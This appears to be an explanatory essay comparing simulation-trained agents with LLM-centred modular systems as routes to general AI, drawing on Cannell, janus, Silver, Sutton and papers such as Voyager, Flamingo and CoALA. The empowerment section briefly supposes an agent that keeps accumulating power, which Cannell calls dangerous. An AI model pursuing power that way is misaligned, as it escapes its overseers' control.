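# Two routes to general AI: agents raised in simulated worlds and systems built from language models

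## The two routes and the terms needed to compare them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and perform roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers disagree about how to build it. On the simulation route, developers train agents through experience in games and simulated worlds, and expect animal-like competence to appear before human-like thought. On the integration route, developers start with a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict human text, and add specialised parts for tasks such as vision, memory and action.

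Both positions appear in a 2022 comment thread on the forum LessWrong, under a post published that September by Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience. The post is titled *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, or "LOVE in a simbox is all you need" for short. "Simbox" is Cannell's word for a sealed simulation in which agents grow up and are tested without knowing of any outside world. One reader objected that raising agents entirely in simulation would waste a great deal of computing power compared with training models on human data. Cannell replied that there was nothing inefficient about VPT, an OpenAI agent that plays Minecraft, or EfficientZero, another game-playing agent.

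The commenter janus disagreed. In the essay "Simulators", from the same month, janus had argued that language models like GPT match none of the AI designs that safety researchers debated in the 2010s, according to *janus simulators* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In a comment on Cannell's post, janus called the worlds of VPT and EfficientZero toys, and expected a world rich enough for AGI to cost more to run. Janus argued that GPT gets its richness from human data, because evolution and thousands of years of culture have already packed knowledge of the world into language. Cannell answered that multiplayer Minecraft might be complex enough, and that agents could be taught language without absorbing the internet. Janus agreed that Minecraft was complex enough in principle, but said the same was true of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Janus thought it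 mattered more whether an environment already contains abstractions fitted to intelligence, as human language does, and therefore considered GPT "the only instance of (proto-) artificial general intelligence we've created".

Cannell thought of models like GPT-3 as "artificial linguistic cortices", each one part of a brain rather than the agent that uses it. A simulated agent could learn to speak as a child does, among adults who talk to it. That might take ten years of data, perhaps from a thousand volunteers giving a couple of weeks each, and Cannell conceded that current systems might not learn quickly enough. Cannell described the game and simulation path as "more or less deepmind's traditional approach" and said it "probably goes through animal-like intelligence first", which systems like VPT were arguably approaching. On the alternative, a "prosaic GPT3 style path", developers build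 specialised modules and gradually integrate them.

The two writers' positions were closer than they sound. Cannell's post predicts that AGI will grow up immersed in human culture and absorb human knowledge, so both writers expected AGI to learn from culture in some way. VPT is also an odd example of learning in simulation, because it learned mostly from videos of people. Defining the parts of each route helps show where the writers disagreed.

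### What each kind of system learns from

An LLM learns from text that people have written. During training, the network reads the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next token, which may be a piece of a word). The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next word more probable. It minimises the sum of −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) over an enormous body of text. In this phase, the model's outputs don't affect what it reads next. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve tasks, often with reinforcement learning, so LLMs and reinforcement learning are not competing approaches.

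Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error, and here the data exists only because the agent acts. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft, whose rules are simple enough to spell out the whole loop:

- **Observation.** The agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, showing the nearby terrain along with its own health, food, water, rest and inventory.
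- **Action.** It picks one of 17 actions, such as moving left, placing a stone or going to sleep.
- **Reward.** The game pays +1 the first time in an episode that the agent unlocks any of 22 achievements, such as drinking water or making a pickaxe. It also takes away 0.1 for each health point lost and gives 0.1 for each one regained.
- **Update.** The training algorithm changes the network so that actions which lead to more reward become more likely.

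An episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps. The next one begins in a newly generated world, so memorising a sequence of moves does not help.

Some RL agents also have a world model, a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to actions, and lets the agent practise on predicted futures. DreamerV3, the system in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), has such a model and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. When its developers switched off its learning signals in turn, they found that it relied mostly on the world model's own objective, which involves no reward. Much of DreamerV3's learning is therefore prediction, as in LLMs, although it predicts a world it has explored itself. This means that prediction and reward don't sharply separate LLMs from RL agents. Its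 successor Dreamer 4, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned to collect diamonds using only recorded play, practising inside its world model and never in the game.

An embodied agent perceives a physical or simulated world from a position in it and changes that world by acting. In Crafter, the body is little more than a square on a grid. The agent still has to remember where the lake was, because it sees only four cells to either side and three up and down, and it dies if it stops eating. An LLM that answers a question has no comparable body, but it has a minimal one in a text adventure, where it types commands and reads what its character sees. Cannell suggested in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* that the simplest useful simbox (simulation sandbox) could be a text game of this kind, with an LLM running the world.

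How hard a task is depends a lot on how much work the body leaves to the agent. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes VPT, an agent that plays through a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions a second. To get one log from a tree it already faces, VPT must hold the attack for 60 actions in a row. An agent that chose at random, with equal odds, whether to attack at each step would manage this about once in 2⁶⁰ tries, or roughly a billion billion. An agent that controls its character through program code can get the same log with one line of code.

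Voyager plays this way, and it also illustrates the term "module", which means a part with its own function that exchanges information with other parts. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) left the weights of the LLM GPT-4 unchanged and put three modules around it. One proposes the next task based on what the agent has and where it is. Another stores programs that worked, indexed by what they do. The third runs each new program in Minecraft and returns any errors to GPT-4 so it can try again.

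The library of programs is a separate part of Voyager, so the researchers could give it to AutoGPT, another LLM agent. AutoGPT had failed all twelve of its attempts at four unfamiliar tasks, but with the library it succeeded in four of twelve. Voyager itself succeeded in all twelve attempts with the library. Without it, Voyager succeeded in eleven and took longer. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a library built by one system can help another. Voyager's modules are mostly prompts and a database, whereas Cannell uses "module" to mean something larger, a trained network comparable to a region of the brain.

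### One task: a shelter for the night

In Minecraft, monsters come out at night, and new players usually take shelter behind walls. The systems above would arrive at this strategy in quite different ways.

A from-scratch agent trains only in its environments, without a network that has already learned from internet data. Hafner trained one such agent, DreamerV2, an earlier system in the Dreamer series, for 50 million steps in Crafter, which has the same night-time danger and no achievement for building a shelter. The agent learned to hide in caves at night and even to dig its own cave and close the entrance with stones. The game's reward for waking up is very unlikely to explain this, since an agent acting at random earns it in about 94% of episodes. More plausibly, agents that happened to have stone between themselves and the zombies lost fewer health points and lived to unlock more achievements,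 so the training updates reinforced the behaviour. Hafner gives no figure for how often the agent built such a cave. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of research tools for the same game, reports that its trained expert builds a shelter on water before it sleeps. Adding a penalty for death also made that expert survive longer, which fits the idea that pressure to stay alive produces this kind of behaviour.

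Behaviour cloning trains an agent to copy recorded human actions, which avoids most of the failed attempts of learning by trial and error. Online videos show the screen but not which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore recorded contractors' keypresses and mouse movements as they played Minecraft, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. They used that network to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web. Their model, VPT, then learned to predict the player's next action from the frames so far, minimising the sum of −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), where a is an action, o an observation and π the agent's rule for choosing actions. LLMs are trained with the same objective, but they predict words instead of actions.

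To teach VPT early-game skills, its developers trained it further on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house from materials like wood, sand and dirt. Afterwards it made 213 times as many crafting tables as before, and it made wooden and stone tools for the first time. The figures measure only items gathered and crafted, so they don't show whether VPT could build a house.

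An LLM may know about the shelter before it plays, without needing 50 million steps of practice. Hafner's paper states that surviving the night is difficult without a shelter such as a cave, which DreamerV2 could learn only by playing. *SmartPlay* (2023), a benchmark that tests LLMs on games, gives models a manual made from the text of Hafner's paper, and cites earlier work in which the manual greatly improved GPT-4's play.

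Using that knowledge to build is harder. In *Collaborating Action by Action* (2025), LLMs build in Minecraft by typing commands. A blueprint check might show that an oak door is missing at certain coordinates, and the model then issues a command to place one there. In *MineCEraft*, Lee, Sidhu and colleagues (2026) removed the blueprint. They wrote 723 building instructions in ordinary language and used software to check the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro met the requirements for shape 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 99% for people. On materials they scored 70% to 93%, compared with 98% for people. The models were fairly good at choosing materials but much worse at placing them correctly. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may have closed some of the gap.

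Like any LLM, Voyager would start from training on text, but it would add practice in the game. GPT-4 would write a program for building a shelter, run it, and revise it using feedback from the game, such as a shortage of planks, for up to four rounds. A separate GPT-4 call would then judge whether the shelter was finished. If it was, Voyager would save the program in its library and could retrieve it the next evening. Voyager thus learns from experience without changing GPT-4's weights.

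### Three questions that the debate runs together

People who debate the two routes often argue at once about where the training data comes from, whether the system is one network or many parts, and whether it has a body. Existing systems combine the answers to these three questions in many ways.

| System | Where its training data comes from | One network or many parts | Body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
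| GPT-3 alone | Human text | One network | None |
| DreamerV2 in Crafter | Its own play | World model plus a network that picks actions | Sees pixels, chooses among 17 actions |
| VPT | Human video, then in some versions its own play | One network when it plays | Sees pixels, uses mouse and keyboard |
| Voyager | Human text, plus programs saved from its own play | GPT-4 plus three modules | Reads text reports, acts through code |
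| Dreamer 4 | Recorded play, then practice in its world model | World model plus a network that picks actions | A Minecraft player's, though it trains outside the game |

Cannell cited VPT as a sign that the simulation path was nearing animal-like intelligence, but it supports his view less well than that suggests. VPT has a body in a simulated world, but when Baker and colleagues left out the human videos and started RL from random weights, the agent never learned to collect logs reliably. After they instead started RL from a version of VPT that had cloned people's early-game play, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. In 2022, then, VPT was better evidence for janus's point about human data than for Cannell's about simulated worlds. Within months, DreamerV3 weakened the evidence for janus's point by finding diamonds with no human data.

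The number of parts does not distinguish the two routes either, because systems on the simulation route can also have several. DreamerV2 already has more than one, and Cannell expects AGI to be the equivalent of a full brain, with modules for long-term planning and for modelling other minds. Having a body does not distinguish them, since Voyager, which is built from a language model, has a body of a kind. The source of the data comes closer, but Cannell eventually wants human language and culture too.

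The remaining disagreement is mostly about the order in which a system acquires its abilities. On the simulation route, an agent first acquires animal-like intelligence, meaning skill at perceiving, moving, exploring and pursuing goals in a world without language, and picks up language later by living among speakers. On the integration route, language comes first, and developers add perception and action to a system that has already learned about the world from text. janus objects to the simulation route because an agent that starts without human text has to rediscover a great deal that it could have learned from the text.

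The RL researchers Richard Sutton and David Silver are prominent advocates of learning mainly from experience, while OpenAI and Anthropic build on language models. Google DeepMind works on both routes and combines them in hybrids such as SIMA 2, which uses the company's Gemini model to play video games.

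## The case for raising general AI in simulated worlds

Cannell's expectation that AI will pass through an animal-like stage had defenders thirty years earlier. In 1991 the machine-learning researcher Stewart Wilson published "The Animat Path to AI". An animat, or artificial animal, is a usually simulated creature with senses, a few possible actions and needs such as food. Wilson proposed building whole animats, starting with very simple ones and working up towards intelligence. The researcher makes the animat's world a little harder, checks whether its existing learning machinery is enough, and adds new machinery only when it isn't. This requires a way to rank worlds by difficulty. In an easy world, the animat can pick the right action from what it senses at that moment. In a harder one it also has to remember things, as DreamerV2 has to remember where the lake is in Crafter.

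Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, gave the best-known argument for this order at about the same time. He judged how hard each ability was by how long evolution took to produce it. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates about 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing within the last 5,000 years. Vertebrates therefore spent more than 99% of their history perceiving, moving and surviving before humans appeared. Brooks concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple to add once a creature can sense and move well enough to survive.

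The dates don't quite prove that. Many animals could see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, and only one lineage developed human language. The last step may have been quick once evolution found it, yet very hard to find. Brooks also rejected the simulated part of this route, because simulations leave out the details that make real environments difficult. He built physical robots instead, on the principle that "the world is its own best model".

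### The argument in six premises

No single writer states the whole case for the simulation route. Assembled from Brooks, Cannell, Silver and Sutton, it goes like this:

1. Most of the difficulty of intelligence lies in perceiving, moving and pursuing goals in a world. Language and abstract reasoning are late additions.
2. The brain acquires nearly all its skills through one general learning system, and an artificial mind could do the same.
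3. An LLM corresponds to one part of such a mind, the part that handles language.
4. A built-in motive can keep an agent learning when nobody is there to reward it.
5. Learning only from human data cannot take a system far beyond what people already know. Learning from the consequences of its own actions can.
6. A simulated world can be rich enough for an agent to develop general learning ability there, and the agent can then use that ability in the real world.

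The argument depends most on the sixth premise, the claim about simulated worlds, because the other premises alone give no reason to build a world for an agent to grow up in. Brooks believed that perception and movement come first, but he built robots. Someone who thinks that human data is too limited could take an LLM and train it further on real tasks.

### One learner for every skill

Cannell describes the human brain as a primate brain scaled up in proportion. If that's right, human intelligence did not need a new kind of brain design, and a simple, general design can gain new abilities just by growing. Cannell adds that evolution arrived at much the same general learner in distant lineages, vertebrate and invertebrate, and repeatedly enlarged it. The brain can also adapt within a single lifetime. For example, its visual system can learn to interpret echoes when it lacks its usual input.

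In a 2015 post, Cannell called this picture the "universal learning machine". The opposing view, evolved modularity, is that evolution built separate innate systems for language, intuitive physics, social life and so on. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who also writes about neuroscience, takes a position between the two in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022). Byrnes starts by assuming that the cortex and cerebellum work as a general learner, but expects the hypothalamus and brainstem to contain many small inherited parts with specific jobs, such as a cluster of cells that controls behaviour related to hunger.

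The difference matters to anyone building a mind because a general learner might be a single algorithm, whereas the inherited parts would have to be worked out one at a time. Byrnes estimated that a full description of what the human brain finds rewarding would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, and Cannell thought that sounded reasonable. A program of a few thousand lines is short, so the simulation route remains possible even if Byrnes is right, provided that someone can work out what those lines should contain.

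Cannell's view of LLMs follows from this picture of the brain. An LLM and the brain's language areas both learn by predicting what comes next, and Cannell cites studies that found similarities between the internal activity of language models and activity recorded in those areas. He takes this as evidence that LLMs reproduce part of a brain. But they reproduce only a part, and their training is unlike a human upbringing. Cannell equates GPT-3's 500 billion training tokens with about 5,000 years of human experience, at 300 tokens a minute, and compares the model to a "massively old and experienced (but also impaired) small linguistic cortex". A fuller mind would use such a cortex as a person does, to talk and think about a world it already knows how to act in.

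Cannell also had a technical reason to doubt that LLMs alone would reach AGI. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, usually about a hundred or fewer. Cannell therefore expected transformers to do well at tasks that people solve in seconds and to struggle with long trains of thought. Cannell wrote in 2022 that feeding a model's own notes back into it would probably help, but that transformers in their current form seemed unlikely to scale to AGI.

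This part of the argument has become weaker. Developers now train LLMs to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. As Silver and Sutton (2025) note in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a model that can keep adding to its own context can in principle run any algorithm. The comparison with a linguistic cortex remains more convincing, but it doesn't specifically favour simulated worlds. If an LLM already works as one part of a mind, a developer could reasonably keep it and build the other parts around it, which is the integration route.

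### Why the agent needs a motive of its own

An LLM learns from every word of its training text, but an agent in an open world has no such steady supply of feedback. Hafner's list of achievements provides feedback in Crafter, but nobody knows how to write a list that leads all the way to general intelligence.

Evolution faced a similar problem. Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but Cannell points out that the brain receives no direct signal measuring this, and reproduction comes far too late to teach an infant to use its hands. Cannell's solution relies on the similar early steps that very different long-term goals share. Almost any goal is easier to reach for an animal that stays alive, understands its surroundings and has resources. Evolution could therefore give brains a general drive to gain influence over the future, which would help animals reproduce even though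 reproduction is not part of how the drive is defined. Cannell thinks AGI will probably need a drive of this kind too.

The strict version of the idea is empowerment, the mutual information between an agent's actions and its later observations. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one thing tells you about another. Here it measures how much an agent's choice of action tells you about what it will see afterwards:

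I(A; O) = Σ p(a) p(o | a) log₂ [ p(o | a) / p(o) ]

The sum runs over every action a and every later observation o. An agent's empowerment is the largest value of I it can get by changing how often it chooses each action. When every action has one certain result, empowerment equals log₂ of the number of different results the agent can bring about.

Take an agent on a grid that can step up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, and that observes only which cell it occupies. In a corridor one cell wide, stepping up or down just bumps it into a wall. It can end up in three different cells after one action, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In the middle of an open room its five actions lead to five different cells, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The gap widens when the agent looks two steps ahead:

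| Where the agent stands | Cells it can reach within two steps | Empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walled into a single cell | 1 | 0 bits |
| Dead end of a long corridor | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Middle of a long corridor | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Corner of a large room | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Middle of a large room | 13 | 3.70 bits |

An agent with this motive would leave the corridor for the room even without a reward for doing so. It would also have a reason to pick up the key to a locked door, because the key lets it reach more cells.

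Empowerment depends on both how many outcomes are possible and how well the agent can control which one happens. Suppose the room has an icy floor. Half the time the chosen action works, and the other half the agent lands at random in one of the same five cells. Each action now has a 60% chance of the intended result and a 10% chance of each of the other four. The agent can still reach five cells in one step, but its empowerment drops from 2.32 bits to 0.55, well below the 1.58 bits it had in the corridor.

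The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In Crafter, DreamerV2 learned to dig a closed cave. The cave seems a poor place over two steps, since few cells are within reach, but much better over a whole night, because it helps the agent survive. A dead agent has zero empowerment, since nothing it does can affect what it observes.

Long horizons take far more computation, however. With five actions there are 25 possible sequences of two steps, nearly ten million of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. Twenty steps is one second of Minecraft at VPT's speed. Any practical agent has to approximate, and Cannell accepts that doing so efficiently is the hard part. Cannell uses "empowerment" loosely, to cover related motives such as curiosity, which rewards an agent for improving its predictions.

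Byrnes objects that infants can't realistically calculate which actions will empower them, so evolution must have supplied cruder drives that tend to have the same effect, such as a fear of heights. He argues that calling all these drives "empowerment" explains very little and hides the risk that they can stop working in a new environment. Cannell replies that infants begin without knowing how to control even their own limbs, and learn through a general drive to control whatever affects them, which then extends to their parents' hidden beliefs and moods. Cannell thinks children even learn to want status this way, while Byrnes strongly believes that people are born with a drive for it.

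Byrnes argues that animals need an inborn liking for places that are usually safe, because an animal in the wrong habitat may get no warning before something eats it, so it can't learn where to live by trial and error. This argument is much weaker for simulated agents, which can die thousands of times, and training can use every death to improve the next attempt. Simulation also has this advantage over robots, since robots break. But this does not show that a general drive for empowerment would be enough, and no experiment has yet raised an agent to anything like general intelligence on such a drive.

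Cannell also calls this motive "quite obviously dangerous". An agent that cared only about its own empowerment would keep accumulating power, so Cannell wants concern for others to take over as the agent matures.

### Where human data runs out

Silver and Sutton also favor learning from experience, but their argument is about data. They accept that a system can become competent at a huge range of tasks by imitating people. But they think developers either have used up or will use up most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong system. Human data also lacks some of what a superhuman system would need, such as proofs and technologies that nobody has come up with yet.

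Their main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics. It first trained on about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, and went on to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A formal proof system checked its work, which gave it a reliable signal even on proofs that no person had seen. Because AlphaProof started from human proofs, it is good evidence that experience can extend human data but weaker evidence that a system can do without it.

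The source of the reward matters too. Developers often improve an LLM's answers by asking people to rate them. If a model proposes cake recipes and an expert judges them before anyone bakes them, the model can't learn that an odd-looking recipe is excellent when the expert expects it to fail. Silver and Sutton argue that such "prejudgement" usually limits how well a model can perform.

They want grounded rewards instead, which come from the environment after the system acts. For example, someone could eat the cake and report whether it was good. People can still supply the reward, as long as they respond to what happened rather than what they expect to happen. In other cases, the reward might be a student's exam results, a patient's resting heart rate or the measured strength of a new material.

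This removes one limit, but someone still has to decide which measurements count. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to turn the user's request and the available signals into a single reward. If the user asks for help getting fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied.

An earlier paper by Silver, Singh and colleagues, *Reward is enough* (2021), went further and hypothesised that maximising reward is sufficient to produce the abilities that make up intelligence, including perception and language. They argued that even a simple goal may demand many different skills in a complex enough world. Cannell gives agents an inner motive because useful rewards are rare in nature, whereas Silver and Sutton think the world is full of usable rewards, such as profit, energy consumption and exam results, once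 an agent has the right connections to it. The scarcity of rewards seems a more pressing problem for a young agent in a wilderness than for a software agent with access to a company's sales figures.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* only partly supports the case for simulated worlds. Silver and Sutton describe an "era of simulation" in which reinforcement learning matched or beat people at backgammon, Go, StarCraft II and other games. They credit that era with systems such as AlphaZero that could discover their own strategies, an ability they say LLM developers later lost. But they also write that these agents "did not leap the gap" to reality, where problems are open-ended and rewards are hard to define.

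Their remedy is more contact with the real world, with little role for bigger games. They describe agents that live in one continuous stream of experience for months or years and act through computers, telescopes and laboratory equipment. They think the change may already have begun among LLMs, which increasingly learn from the results of running code. Nearly everything in the paper is compatible with building on a language model.

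### Silver's company and the flat Earth

Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue a purer version of the idea. The London start-up raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, in Europe's largest ever seed round, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. By September it had hired six people it calls cofounders. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, including Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning. The company plans to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's cloud, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

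The goal is a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, without relying on human data. *The Superlearner*, a page by the investor Index Ventures, says such a system would ultimately rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by another investor, Sequoia Capital, calls the bet "genuinely contrarian" and the timeline uncertain. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the method works.

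Wired interviewed Silver that April for *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. He wanted an elite laboratory focused entirely on this approach, not "a corner of another place dedicated to LLMs". *The Shape of the Ask*, an essay that discusses the interview, reports that Silver expects the next major advance to come from systems that learn through trial and error and simulated experience.

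Silver illustrated the limits of LLMs with a thought experiment. He said that an LLM taken back to a time when everyone believed the Earth was flat would go on believing it too, unless it could interact with the real world. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* makes the same point with more examples. A system that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events through spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these stages by running experiments and changing their minds.

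An LLM might do a little better than Silver thinks. Old texts record observations as well as beliefs, and a model that reasoned carefully about the Earth's round shadow during lunar eclipses might begin to doubt that the Earth was flat. Silver is right that it would still need some way to check. But a simulated world can also contain its makers' mistakes. If people who believed in a flat Earth had built a simulation, they would have made its Earth flat, and an agent raised there would have concluded from its own observations that the Earth was flat.

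What an agent can discover in a simulation depends on the subject. In Go, the simulation contains the complete rules of the game, so AlphaZero's discoveries are just as valid outside it. A proof checker applies the rules of formal mathematics just as exactly. A simulation of chemistry or economics can only be as accurate as its makers' knowledge, unless they correct it with new measurements. Ineffable's agents could therefore discover new mathematics inside their simulations, but not new physics.

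Cannell would also expect less from a superlearner that starts from nothing. Cannell writes that if you raised Einstein in a village around 400 BCE, you might get a Plato at best, and more likely a farmer, because people achieve a great deal by building on what others have learned. A superlearner without human data would have to reproduce the work of a whole civilisation. It could run many agents at once, faster than real time, but janus's objection that human text already contains the results would still apply.

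### A world too big to simulate

Sutton, Silver's co-author, goes further in doubting simulation. He and a former student, Khurram Javed, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and has to keep updating its approximations. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake".

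Oak Lab is aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, while Cannell puts the human brain at about 100 trillion synapses. If one parameter is roughly equivalent to one synapse, Oak Lab's agent couldn't hold a complete copy of even one person it talks to, and the world has billions of people. A simulator would need vastly more capacity than the agent just to reproduce a village accurately.

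The agent must therefore simplify, and the best simplification depends on where it is and what it is doing, so it has to keep learning as these change. If it stopped learning when it left its simulation, it would be stuck with a single simplification suited to the simulation rather than to its new surroundings.

Continual learning can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the weight changes that teach a neural network something new wipe out what it learned before. Sutton says that this is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he helped develop. The algorithm regularly resets a few of the network's least useful units so that the network can keep learning. This doesn't ensure that the network remembers what it has already learned, so Sutton's cure is still a prediction. Sutton also estimates that LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence, which resembles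 Cannell's view that they are one part of a brain.

Cannell's post, which predates Oak Lab, contains a reply to the big world hypothesis. Cannell argues that a simulation doesn't have to match the real world, because "intelligence transcends physics". A general learner picks up the physics of whatever world it lives in, so the simulated world only needs to be rich and interesting enough to develop that ability to learn. The simulation can also save a lot of computing by working out fine detail only where an agent is looking, as video games do. The computing required then depends mainly on the number of agents, not the size of the world.

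A further step in Cannell's plan strengthens the reply. After testing designs in simulation, developers would train the best one again outside it. The agents' knowledge of their simulated world could then be completely wrong about ours without doing much harm, because developers would keep the learner's design and let it learn again. Sutton and Javed's objection is much less serious for a system that keeps learning in the real world than for an agent that stops learning when it leaves its simulation. Silver may accept part of the objection too, since The Decoder reports that Ineffable wants its system to learn endlessly.

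How much an agent can learn in simulation beforehand remains in dispute, and "rich enough" is a weak point in Cannell's reply. Wilson wanted a scale of difficulty for simulated worlds in 1991, but researchers still have none they can use to predict which world will produce a general learner. Janus's example of the Game of Life suggests that complexity alone can't be the test. Researchers have to raise agents in these worlds and see whether what they learn carries over to unfamiliar games and to robots. If it doesn't, most of the learning would have to happen in Cannell's final training run, where the agent could draw on the same human knowledge that an LLM has from the start.

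## The case for building general AI from language models and added modules

The case for the integration route builds on janus's point that human text already contains the results of evolution and culture. Those results took many failed attempts to reach, but books mainly record what worked. For example, people learned to boil water before drinking it through a great many illnesses, but a reader can learn this from one sentence. Training an LLM is expensive, but supporters of this route expect it to be far cheaper than repeating the search that produced the text.

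In the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen argues that internet text poses so many difficult problems that a large enough network has to learn general skills, including how to learn, rather than only memorise phrases. For example, a network that has kept track of the clues in a detective story can better predict the murderer's name near the end. If Branwen is right, nobody needs to rank worlds by difficulty, as Wilson wanted to, because people have already written down problems of every difficulty.

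In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues at AI21 Labs (2022) suggested calling LLMs "language and knowledge" models for much the same reason. They also listed what the models lacked. An LLM can't know today's exchange rate, because its training ended before today, and it has never seen a company's private client list. LLMs were also bad at some exact reasoning. GPT-3, for example, could add two-digit numbers but gave confident wrong answers with four digits. Karpas and colleagues proposed keeping the LLM and adding what was missing. Whether that plan can lead to AGI depends on how well the added parts work together.

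### Joining parts with words

In a MRKL system (pronounced "miracle"), a neural network called the router reads each request and sends it to a suitable module, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database. If no module fits, the router sends the request to the LLM. Suppose someone writes that they had twelve balls and dropped one, and asks how many are left. The router has to recognise a subtraction and pass 12 − 1 to the calculator, which returns 11.

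Karpas and colleagues trained their version, Jurassic-X, to extract sums from questions, using only examples with one-digit numbers. It then correctly answered every addition problem with numbers of up to nine digits. Without a calculator, GPT-3's accuracy fell from 100% on two-digit additions to 25.5% on four digits and 9.3% on five.

The calculator made no mistakes, so every error came from the network passing it the wrong sum. These errors could be common. A version trained only on numerals got 15.6% of questions right when the numbers were written as words, while one trained on words and tested on numerals got 98.7% right. The developers therefore still had to teach the network to use the calculator reliably.

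Zeng, Attarian and colleagues (2022), in *Socratic Models*, used words to connect large networks that had already learned different things, with no further training. Their system captions a photo like this:

1. A vision-language model compares the photo with long lists of places and objects, and returns the best matches. It also estimates how many people are present.
2. A template inserts these words into a prompt, and GPT-3 writes several possible captions.
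3. The vision-language model scores each caption against the photo, and the system outputs the best one.

On a sample of 100 photos, the system scored 44.5 on CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match those that people wrote. The best earlier system that wasn't trained on captions for the task scored 18.0, and a system with that training scored 152.4. GPT-3 receives only a few words about each photo. Zeng and colleagues found that the system's captions often left out details such as the colour of a shirt, a facial expression or how objects were arranged.

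### Feeding images into the language model

DeepMind's Flamingo, also from April 2022, avoids this loss by passing image features directly into the LLM. To build it, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) took a trained vision network and a trained LLM of 70 billion parameters, left the weights of both unchanged, and trained new parts to connect them.

One new part, the Perceiver Resampler, condenses the features of an image or video into 64 vectors. Other new layers sit between the LLM's existing layers and let the text draw on those vectors. The first step in each of these layers has roughly this form:

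h′ = h + tanh(α) · f(h, v)

Here h is the LLM's internal representation of the text, v is the set of image vectors, f is the new computation and α is a learned number. Because α starts at zero and tanh(0) = 0, the combined system initially behaves exactly like the original LLM. As training changes α, visual information begins to affect the output. The system is still trained to predict the next word, but its prediction now also depends on the images that came before it.

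Flamingo's training data included 43 million web pages and about two billion captioned images. With 32 examples of a task in its prompt, it beat the best specially trained systems on 6 of 16 benchmarks, using about a thousandth as much task-specific data. On the captioning dataset that Zeng and colleagues used, it scored 84.3 without any example images. The comparison with Socratic Models is rough, because the two scores come from different samples of photos and Flamingo needed a great deal of new training while Socratic Models needed none. It still suggests that words convey only limited visual information. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of vision-language models, presents Flamingo as a template for systems that add learned visual adapters to a frozen LLM.

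### A request passing through an agent loop

An LLM keeps no information between calls. A task with many steps therefore requires a program that stores information, calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model outputs. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposes CoALA, a framework for such programs.

Older AI systems such as Soar already had several kinds of memory and a repeating decision cycle. But researchers had to write many of Soar's rules by hand and describe its world in logical terms, which limited where it could work. An LLM can take in almost any text, and it has learned from its training data what tends to follow from what. Sumers and colleagues therefore suggested a design that borrows much from these older systems but puts an LLM at the centre.

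CoALA divides memory into four kinds. Working memory holds what the agent needs for its current decision, episodic memory stores past events, and semantic memory stores facts. Procedural memory stores how to do things, in the LLM's weights and the agent's code.

Sumers and colleagues sketched a shopping assistant as an example. Suppose a customer asks it for boots like their last pair, but waterproof. The request might go through the loop as follows:

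| Part | What it receives | What it returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working memory | The customer's message | A prompt with the request, the conversation so far and the possible actions |
| LLM, planning | That prompt | A decision to look up the customer's last boots |
| Episodic memory | The customer's account number and the word "boots" | A record of brown ankle boots in size 39 |
| LLM, reasoning | The record and the request | A search for waterproof brown ankle boots in size 39 |
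| Semantic memory | The search | Four products from the shop's catalogue |
| LLM, evaluating | The four products and the request | A ranking, with two products rejected as merely water-resistant |
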